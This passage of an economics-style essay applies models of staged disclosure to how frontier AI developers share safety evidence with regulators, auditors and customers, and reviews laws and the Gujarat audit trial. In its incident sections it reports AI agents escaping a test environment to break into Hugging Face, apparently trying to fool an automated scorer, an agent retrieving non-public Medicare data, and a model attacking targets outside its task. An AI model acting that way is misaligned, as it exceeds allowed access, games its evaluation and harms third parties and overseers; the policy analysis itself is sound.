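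The prosecutor's gain from this approach is limited. Evidence about innocent people cannot raise the judge's belief in their guilt on average, even if she is slow to change her mind. Her average belief about the innocent therefore stays at or below 0.25, so it can ever reach 0.5 for at most half of them. Adding all the guilty gives an upper limit of 62.5 per cent of defendants. Nobody has shown that the prosecutor can reach that limit, and the best sequence of tests is hard to find even in simple cases.

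The order of the reports also affects a slow reasoner's final belief. Suppose an evaluator starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees two tests that are each right 75 per cent of the time but give opposite results. The results should cancel out, leaving the belief at 0.5. With α equal to one half, the evaluator instead ends at about 0.49 if the bad result comes second and 0.51 if the good one does. The effect is small here, but it could change the decision in a close case.

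Some mistakes in an evaluator's reasoning give the sender no advantage from disclosing in instalments. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* cites two recent papers, by Kobayashi and by Yang and Yang, which find that the sender never gains from instalments if the evaluator's updating is "divisible", meaning that she ends with the same belief whether the evidence arrives all at once or in parts. An agency could come close to divisible updating by reopening the whole file whenever new evidence arrives and working forward from its original prior. It might still be too cautious, but repeating a result would no longer change its belief.

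An evaluator who forgets that several reports share a source is easier to exploit. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Levy and co-authors showed in 2022 that a sender facing such an evaluator can produce almost any pattern of beliefs. For example, a trial that gives the correct result 60 per cent of the time should raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.6. If the company describes that trial in four documents and the strict agency treats them as four independent trials, the agency's belief rises above 0.8, which is enough for it to approve.

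Unlike the gains in Khantadze and colleagues' theorem, these gains from repetition don't require anyone to decide before all the reports are out. A company that wins approvals by releasing its results gradually could be benefiting from either effect. An experiment could separate them by sending two groups of evaluators the same series of reports and requiring the lenient members of only one group to decide before the last report. Any extra approvals in that group would come from the early decisions.

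## What do frontier AI developers reveal, to whom and when?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that build the most capable AI systems run most of the tests on their own models and hold most of the results. Government institutes, outside evaluators, regulators, customers and the public want to know whether a model is safe enough, and they get their evidence at different times. This resembles the setting of the theorem, but in most jurisdictions a developer doesn't need approval to release a model, so it is less obvious what the evaluators decide.

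These evaluators still make decisions that matter to the developer. A customer decides whether to buy access to the model, an auditor whether to endorse or criticise the company's safety claims, and an insurer whether to cover AI-related harm. A regulator or a parliament decides whether to open an inquiry, and not opening one counts as approval.

Whether a developer needs to disclose anything also depends on what the evaluator does without new information. A cautious customer won't buy, so the developer has to produce evidence, but a regulator won't open an inquiry, which is already the decision the developer wants. In the theory, the sender publishes nothing until an evaluator who would approve on the prior alone has decided. But a regulator can open an inquiry on any day, so a developer that wants to avoid one has a reason to stay silent for as long as it can.

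### Evidence before and after release

Government testers are often the first outsiders to examine a new model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

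Private evaluators may also see a model before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that these evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's behaviour and risks and often cites outside tests. Regulators receive other documents. California, for example, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks of models they use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out that neither the Californian law nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose.

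Some developers also publish reports on the risks of their models and let outsiders review them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the companies that build them, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR read five passages left out of the public version. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

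Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments of AI developers use only public information, which rarely shows how the company ran a test or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. A developer that opens its files usually does so under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which nobody can yet achieve.

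A developer may have good reasons to tell some people before others. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues recommend that developers first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, then publish this after a short delay. They would also give the public only a summary of how the company uses its models, and reserve details of how independently the models work for trusted third parties. They cite trade secrets, security and the risk that rivals will speed up their own work. A developer following this advice could stage its disclosure without trying to win more approvals, so the order of its reports alone can't show what it intended.

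### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An embedded evaluator has access comparable to an employee's, so she can test the product, watch a model's training and question the staff.

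Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

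On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
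| 2 | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Evaluators in the two higher tiers can challenge redactions in public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it keeps customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture off limits. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

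In October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI continued to work with outsiders. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities.

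### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three episodes from 2026 show the order in which evidence about OpenAI reached different people. The dates can't show whether OpenAI chose that order, or why.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and the other published accounts give these dates:

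| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to agents in the security test and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software server. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in without knowing who was responsible. |
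| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first notice. |
| 29 July | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research start work at OpenAI's offices. |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents more findings at a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs. |

In its notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. It did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. In August, OpenAI described both alerts and conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The explanation of the agents' motives also changed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand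 how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Anyone who judged the incident in July therefore had a less complete account than someone who waited until the end of August.

The outside researchers worked under limits that OpenAI set. OpenAI asked them to cover 26 June to 13 July, which left out incidents in May and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general account of the terms. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say so.

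OpenAI also gave them more than it had first agreed to. They had planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the evidence. METR took no payment for the work, although it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

OpenAI had drawn on the outside researchers' work for its own report, but the researchers had not seen that report before the two were published on 26 August. The same-day publication looked like a joint release, but the researchers had been unable to check or comment on OpenAI's claims, so readers had to compare the two accounts themselves.

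### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, US time, another OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and test runs. On 10 September, Australian time, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, took the portal offline and informed Australia's signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, and Prime Minister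 Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

OpenAI waited about four weeks before telling any Australian official about the Medicare breach. In that time it published its Hugging Face report and began to release a new flagship model. The Hugging Face incident was separate and much larger, but customers and other readers formed their opinions of OpenAI without knowing about the Medicare breach.

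OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to share partial information early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that the email went to a technical inbox and not to a minister because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

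Others besides OpenAI cared about timing. On 18 September a member of a minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was going to publish the incident. Information Age reports that the agency's head of information security planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would make nothing public without the agency's consent. An evaluator who has received evidence may have her own reasons to keep it from others, and the models of staged disclosure leave out this possibility.

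### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was much quicker to publish its concerns about Astra, its new flagship model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises to reduce the risks of a High model sufficiently before releasing it, and to add safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical. On 7 August it told the public that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

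On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted those tools and said a broadly available version was coming soon, but gave no date.

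AFP reported that the rollout to selected customers began on 3 September. On 28 September AISI published results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

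A customer who bought access in the first 25 days therefore knew OpenAI's own assessment but not these results. AISI tested the model without safeguards that the released product would have, so the figures describe what the model could do and tended to do, not how often the product would do it. If AISI gave OpenAI the results before the release, OpenAI had evidence that its customers lacked when it decided to release the model.

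### Does the developer control the evidence?

The theorem assumes that evaluators learn only what the sender reveals. That was false in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew it was involved. AISI likewise produced its own evidence about Astra. OpenAI had far more control over what others learned in the Medicare case. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, Information Age reports.

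A sender who controls only part of what evaluators learn can still gain from staged disclosure. In the earlier example, agencies with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 review 240 medicines, half of them good. Suppose outsiders expose some of the bad ones before the lenient agency decides, and everyone knows how often this happens. If they expose a third of the bad medicines, or 40, then 120 of the remaining 200 are good, and the lenient agency approves all 200 without any report from the sender. Outside discovery has replaced his first test, and he still wins 350 approvals in total. His gain over a joint report falls from 50 approvals to 30 if outsiders expose half of the bad medicines, and disappears if they expose three quarters. An occasional discovery by a victim or a journalist may therefore do little to limit a developer, and may even make its remaining products look safer.

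The assumption that the sender commits to reporting every result fits less well. In its framework, OpenAI promises safeguards that depend on its test results, but it had no comparable rule for telling outsiders about breaches. According to KBC, Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary notices.

OpenAI has since moved closer to commitment. By 18 September, news reports described deadlines of 6 or 12 business days for publishing incidents, depending on how much investigation they needed. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify anyone affected immediately, and that it had told New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. He also told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. The theory predicts that it would, but OpenAI had other reasons to say so because it had just apologised to a parliament.

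Without such a duty, what evaluators can infer from a developer's silence depends on whether they think it has looked for problems. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites. If the inquiry believes the search was thorough, it can treat the absence of reported breaches as good news. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's silence about any particular website was therefore weaker evidence that no breach had occurred, because it might not have reached the relevant records.

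### Do the evaluators ask related questions?

The evaluators' questions are related, since they concern the same models and company, but good news for one evaluator may be bad news for another. Evidence that Astra is very good at finding security flaws appeals to a customer who wants to protect a network and worries a regulator who fears attacks. The customer and the regulator resemble the farm agency and the water agency in the pesticide example. OpenAI's notice of 21 July had both kinds of reader. It described an unprecedented security incident and also encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models.

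Unlike evidence about capabilities, evidence that a filter reliably blocks attacks makes both the customer and the regulator more willing to accept the model, as a successful trial did with the two medicine agencies. A developer following the theory would therefore take safeguard evidence first to the evaluator who is easiest to satisfy, but no fixed order may be good enough for capability evidence.

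Different evaluators also appear to apply different standards, though none publishes a numerical threshold. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low impact, while the chair of the parliamentary inquiry called it "utterly unacceptable". This is weak evidence of different thresholds, because the agency was rating the damage to its systems and the chair was judging the conduct of a company that took weeks to report the breach. Customers' standards probably differ more clearly. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments has more to lose than a student who wants help with an essay, so it should demand stronger evidence about the same model.

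The models also assume that an evaluator cares only about getting her own decision right. An evaluator who depends on developers for access also has to consider whether she will keep it. METR and Redwood acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected some of their choices in drafting and redacting the Hugging Face report. METR adds that they stand by their substantive conclusions. Because a developer decides whom to invite next time, it can influence such an evaluator even without choosing its tests strategically.

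### Can later evaluators read the earlier evidence?

In the theorem, every report is public, as OpenAI's notices are. On 18 September, for instance, the Australian minister's staff learned from the news that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents overseas, and used this to guess what the company might publish about theirs.

Developers share much other evidence privately. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only some METR staff may see. Even bodies within the same government can hear at different times. The AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare breach nine days after the agency that ran the portal did.

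A developer can get the benefit of staged disclosure without a second public report by giving an auditor private access to its files. Suppose customers replace the lenient medicine agency and an auditor replaces the strict one. The developer publishes the coarse test and shows the finer one only to the auditor. If the auditor's opinion comes out after the customers have bought, the developer wins the full 350 approvals, counting one customer per product. If customers read the opinion before buying, the total falls to 300.

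The developer's influence over publication can therefore matter as much as the order in which it discloses evidence. A routine delay would serve the developer better than a veto, because customers cannot infer anything from a missing opinion when every opinion appears late. If the developer can instead block unfavourable opinions, and customers know that the auditor has finished, they will treat a missing opinion as bad news and buy only products the auditor has endorsed.

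Delays are common, although there is no sign that developers arrange them for this purpose. According to METR, its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November. Careful reviews take time, and the outside researchers at OpenAI needed three visits to get the data they wanted.

### Are the decisions final?

Most evaluators' decisions are not final, and the theorem fits worst here. METR updated its review of Anthropic's February report after the company revised the text, and METR (2026) promised a further update if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Governments can also change their minds. After the Medicare breach became public, Australia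 launched a task force and began to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Customers can often cancel too. Suppose a model brings in revenue evenly over six months, and a customer drops it as soon as new evidence appears 25 days after release. The customer will have paid about 14 per cent of the full six-month amount. In the medicine example with free withdrawal, the sender's gain from staging would shrink from 0.208 approvals per product to about 0.03. The gain would be larger if most of the revenue came in the first weeks, or if the customer took time to react.

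Some customers cannot leave so easily. To switch models, a company that has built its product around one has to test a replacement, rewrite software and retrain staff, so it may keep a model that it would not choose again. Waiting for better evidence before committing would protect the company, but a rival that adopts the model at once may win its customers. Staging needs early decisions to be final, and this comes closest to holding for a company that signs a long contract or builds on a model before the auditors have published.

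## Which reporting rules would reduce the sender's advantage?

A regulator can write rules that change some of the theorem's assumptions. In the example with 240 medicines, half of them good, one agency approves a medicine when the probability that it is good reaches 0.6, and the other when it reaches 0.8. The sender gets 300 approvals with a joint report and 350 with staged disclosure. The 50 extra approvals are all bad medicines approved by the lenient agency. A good rule would prevent those mistakes without leading the sender to produce less evidence.

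### One filing date or one decision date

The simplest rule would make the sender file each report with every evaluator on the same day. This would stop him from reporting privately, but he would still gain from staging because staged reports are already public. He could file the coarse test with both agencies, collect the lenient agency's 200 approvals, and file the finer test with both agencies a month later.

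A rule removes the sender's gain only if it stops every agency from deciding until he has filed his last test. The total then falls to 300. The drawback is delay, although the lenient agency loses nothing by waiting here, because staging left it with no surplus. Patients lose by waiting when the early evidence is stronger than an agency's threshold requires.

A more serious objection is that the sender may test less. In the earlier example with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, a sender limited to one joint report stopped trying to persuade the strict agency and never ran the stronger test. A common date is also hard to arrange when agencies in several countries keep their own calendars. An AI developer's customers make decisions every day, so the nearest equivalent for them is a rule that the developer must publish all evaluations of a model, including those by outsiders, before selling access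 to it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to hold back Astra for another 25 days, until AISI's results were public.

### Telling earlier evaluators and letting them act

A duty to update would require the sender to pass new evidence to evaluators who have already decided. This matters only when the later reports would otherwise be private, as when an auditor sees a more detailed test than the customers did, or when a developer discovers a breach that no outsider knows about. However, a sender who must pass on any new evidence he finds has less reason to look for it.

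An update also achieves little if the evaluator can't act on it. If evaluators can reopen or withdraw decisions, which were assumed to be final, the sender's gain per medicine falls from 0.208 to 0.208d, where d is the share of an approval's value that he collects before he loses it. The best objection is again that the sender may cancel the second test, since it now puts his earlier approvals at risk, but a regulator can make that test compulsory.

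Withdrawal also has to be possible in practice. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), others can keep running their copies whatever the regulator decides. The share d is then close to 1, so the evidence has to come before the release.

### Who writes the test plan?

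A sender who had to publish his test plan in advance and report every result would still gain from staging, because the theorem already assumes this commitment. He could register the whole staged procedure, with the coarse test first and the finer one after the lenient agency's decision, and follow it exactly. The rule would stop him from running tests in secret and showing only the best result.

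If the evaluators wrote the plan, they could require a test that shows whether each medicine is good before anyone decides. Each agency would then approve the 120 good medicines, so the sender would win 240 approvals under either procedure. This rule removes the sender's power to choose how precise the evidence is. However, the evaluators must know what to test for, which is difficult when a product changes every few months.

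A sender who knows the evaluators' plan also knows what they won't examine closely. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model an auditor who announces how much attention each kind of harm will get, and a developer who then decides where to spend money on safety. (The audit statistics contain deliberate noise to protect the people in the data.) The developer minimises its own costs plus the harm the audit is likely to expose.

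In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, three kinds of harm are equally large, but the auditor considers one of them three times as important as each of the others. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer reduces each harm by about 16 per cent. If the auditor concentrates on the most important harm, the developer reduces that one by 31 per cent and the other two by only 5 per cent each. Total harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, but harm weighted by importance falls from 4.19 to 3.97. The rise in total harm can therefore be worth accepting if the auditor's priorities are right. Burnat and Davidson also prove that uneven attention can make the outcome worse, for instance when two harms are otherwise alike and the auditor gives at least as much weight to the one it watches less closely.

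An evaluator can limit this problem by publishing the rules of the audit but choosing at random what to check. The developer then knows that any part of its work might be checked, but not which parts will be.

### Evidence the sender does not control

Independent access lets somebody else test the product, so the sender no longer controls all the evidence. Suppose a public test reveals the truth about each medicine with probability r before either agency decides, and otherwise reveals nothing. If the test works, both agencies approve a good medicine and refuse a bad one, for an average of one approval, whatever the sender does. If it doesn't, he is back in the original problem. His expected approvals per medicine are:

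- joint report: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 1.25
- staged reports: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 1.458

Staged reports win the sender 0.208(1 − r) more approvals per medicine than a joint report, where r is the share of medicines that outsiders test. If outsiders test half of the 240 medicines, the sender wins 270 approvals with a joint report and 295 with staged ones, so his gain from staging falls from 50 approvals to 25. The lenient agency's surplus under staging rises from zero to 0.1 per medicine.

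Random testing starts to reduce the sender's gain with the first medicine tested. But in the earlier example, outsiders who exposed only bad products could expose a third of them without reducing the gain. Independent testers should therefore choose products at random and publish the good results as well as the bad.

The test also has to come before the lenient agency decides. Otherwise, that agency still approves 200 medicines, 80 of them bad, and only the strict agency benefits.

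The main drawback of access is that it could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. The strongest objection to relying on access is that testers may go easy on the developer. A legal right of access would remove testers' fear of not being invited back, but auditors who want the developer to hire them again would still feel pressure to be lenient.

### Auditors whom the company does not choose

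An experiment in India shows how much that pressure can matter. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The safeguards on paper were that auditors needed technical qualifications, that they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and that the regulator could strike them off for false reports.

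Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half of the plants, 233, for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than the measurements would have cost.
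- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

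The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme. Six months after the last audit, the plants' pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

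Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the fee or the repeat visits. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to please whoever might rehire them. Auditors still filed some false reports under the new system, placing 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14 per cent.

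Under the old system, the Gujarat auditors invented results rather than staging their disclosure, which is a more basic failure than the theorem covers. But the trial matters for every rule that relies on an outside auditor, because independent evidence reduces the sender's gain only if it is true. A company that chooses its auditor may also be able to choose when the audit starts, and so which decisions come before it.

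The best objection to assigning auditors at random is that it requires many competent auditors and an agreed way to measure. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year and standard methods for sampling smoke and wastewater. Few organisations can test a frontier AI model, and one that knows biology may know little about computer security. A public body could still assign auditors within each speciality and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The threat of penalties also mattered in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off water or electricity to roughly one plant in ten in the year before the trial. Better audits of AI developers may change less if nobody acts on the results.

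Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and a body that audits the auditors. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat results suggest that any reform should address how auditors are paid early on.

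### When several parties hold evidence

Once outsiders have access, an evaluator may hear from the company, an auditor and perhaps a rival. The evaluator must then choose whether they report at the same time or in turn. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, study several senders who each design a test for one decision maker, who sees all the results before deciding. They find that reporting in turn can't produce a more informative outcome than reporting at the same time. With only two possible states of the world, reporting in turn is always less informative, apart from ties.

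For example, suppose an agency believes that a chemical is harmful with probability 0.5. It will require filters if that probability reaches 0.6 and ban the chemical if it reaches 0.8. A filter maker wants filters to be required but would lose business if the chemical were banned. A factory that uses the chemical can switch to a substitute, so it is equally happy with no rule or a ban, but it does not want to pay for filters.

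The threat of a later reply can keep an early sender quiet. Suppose the filter maker reports first. It could publish a test that sometimes raises the probability to 0.6, but the factory would respond with a second test that moves the probability to either 0.5 or 0.8. Either way, nobody would buy filters, and the filter maker would risk a ban. So it publishes nothing, the factory is content to do the same, and the agency learns nothing. If the two firms have to report at the same time, the agency learns the full truth in the only equilibrium, because at any uncertain belief one of the firms would gain by adding a test.

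Hu and Sobel (2019), in *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, are more cautious about simultaneous reports. In their model, several experts know the same facts and choose how many to disclose. If at least two of them disclose everything, no expert can change the outcome by holding back, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. But this equilibrium is fragile when the experts would all prefer to disclose less. Once Hu and Sobel rule out strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, the experts in the simplest cases disclose the least that any equilibrium allows.

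Suppose ten facts come in a fixed order, and one expert wants the evaluator to learn the first three, a second wants the first five, and a third wants the first seven. The evaluator then learns seven, and could have learned as much by asking only the third expert. Hu and Sobel also find that in the simplest cases an evaluator who consults the experts in turn can do as well as one who hears them together, but no better. To do as well, the evaluator must be able to choose the order in which to consult them, go back to an expert with more questions, and commit to closing the inquiry. When the facts concern several separate issues, either procedure may bring out more facts than the other.

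Both models have only one decision, so they do not test the theorem's central advantage. But they suggest that a regulator who hears from a developer and its auditor should set the timetable itself. If the developer sets it, the regulator may lose information even before other evaluators are involved.

### What the law requires

Current laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure and seldom require an authority's approval before a model is released, so there is often no formal approval to reopen.

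The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that doesn't comply. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also promise to update the safety report they give the Commission's AI Office if the report's reasoning no longer holds. The EU therefore comes closest to combining independent access, a duty to update and a power to act on the new information.

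DLA Piper (2026) finds three US state laws very similar in scope and substance. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report on their models, and to send risk assessments and incident reports to state officials. The main difference is that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules on their independence, but no general duty to hire one.

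President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

| Law or accord | What developers disclose at release | Who hears about serious incidents, and when | Independent audit | Can an authority reverse a release? |
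|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety report to the AI Office, from signatories of the code | AI Office, without undue delay | The Commission can order its own evaluation | Yes, through restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53 | Public transparency report | State emergency office, within 15 days | Not required | No approval to reopen |
| New York RAISE Act | Public transparency report | State officials, within 72 hours | Not required | No approval to reopen |
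| Illinois SB 315 | Public transparency report | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | No approval to reopen |
| White House accord | No binding duty | No binding duty | Voluntary | No |

Even the most demanding state law, in Illinois, is far from removing the sender's advantage. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. But the auditor can still hope for next year's contract, as the Gujarat auditors could. The audit also checks whether the developer follows the law and its own published plan, rather than whether a model is safe.

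Disclosure under the Illinois law resembles a staged procedure. The developer publishes its transparency report by the day it releases a model. After each annual audit, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and send both to the emergency agency and the attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The public and both offices have the same deadline, but customers may have bought access many months earlier. A developer could therefore comply fully with the law while its least demanding customers decide with the least evidence.

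Developers have to update only some of what they disclose. A developer that makes a material change to its safety plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can revise its own test plan and explain afterwards. Under the engrossed text, a developer that learns more after reporting an incident may file an amended report but does not have to. The public cannot obtain incident reports through freedom-of-information requests and would see only anonymous, combined figures from the state, starting in 2029.

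The Illinois law defines a critical incident narrowly, covering only certain events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An event like the Medicare breach would probably not qualify unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in this way. Even if it did qualify, the law would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian agency.

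No rule coordinates these deadlines across borders. If a developer used all the time each law allowed, New York and Illinois could learn of an incident twelve days before California. A simple improvement would be to require developers to report to every entitled authority by the shortest deadline.

### When staging protects people

Some information should reach some people first. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, publishing the flaw immediately helps attackers as well as the people who must fix it. Software companies often get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should similarly give defenders early access to models that are good at hacking.

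The model is a race between an attacker and a defender. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. A better AI model speeds up both sides, but the attacker still has fewer steps. As the shared AI model improves from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, and the defender is hardly better off. If only the defender has Mythos Preview at first, attacks become less frequent. With two flaws to repair, the best head start is 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days.

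The 168-day figure should not guide policy by itself. Landolt and colleagues took the speed of each side from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, rather than measuring it, and the best head start falls to 12 weeks if there is only one flaw. The qualitative argument is stronger and has some practical support. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

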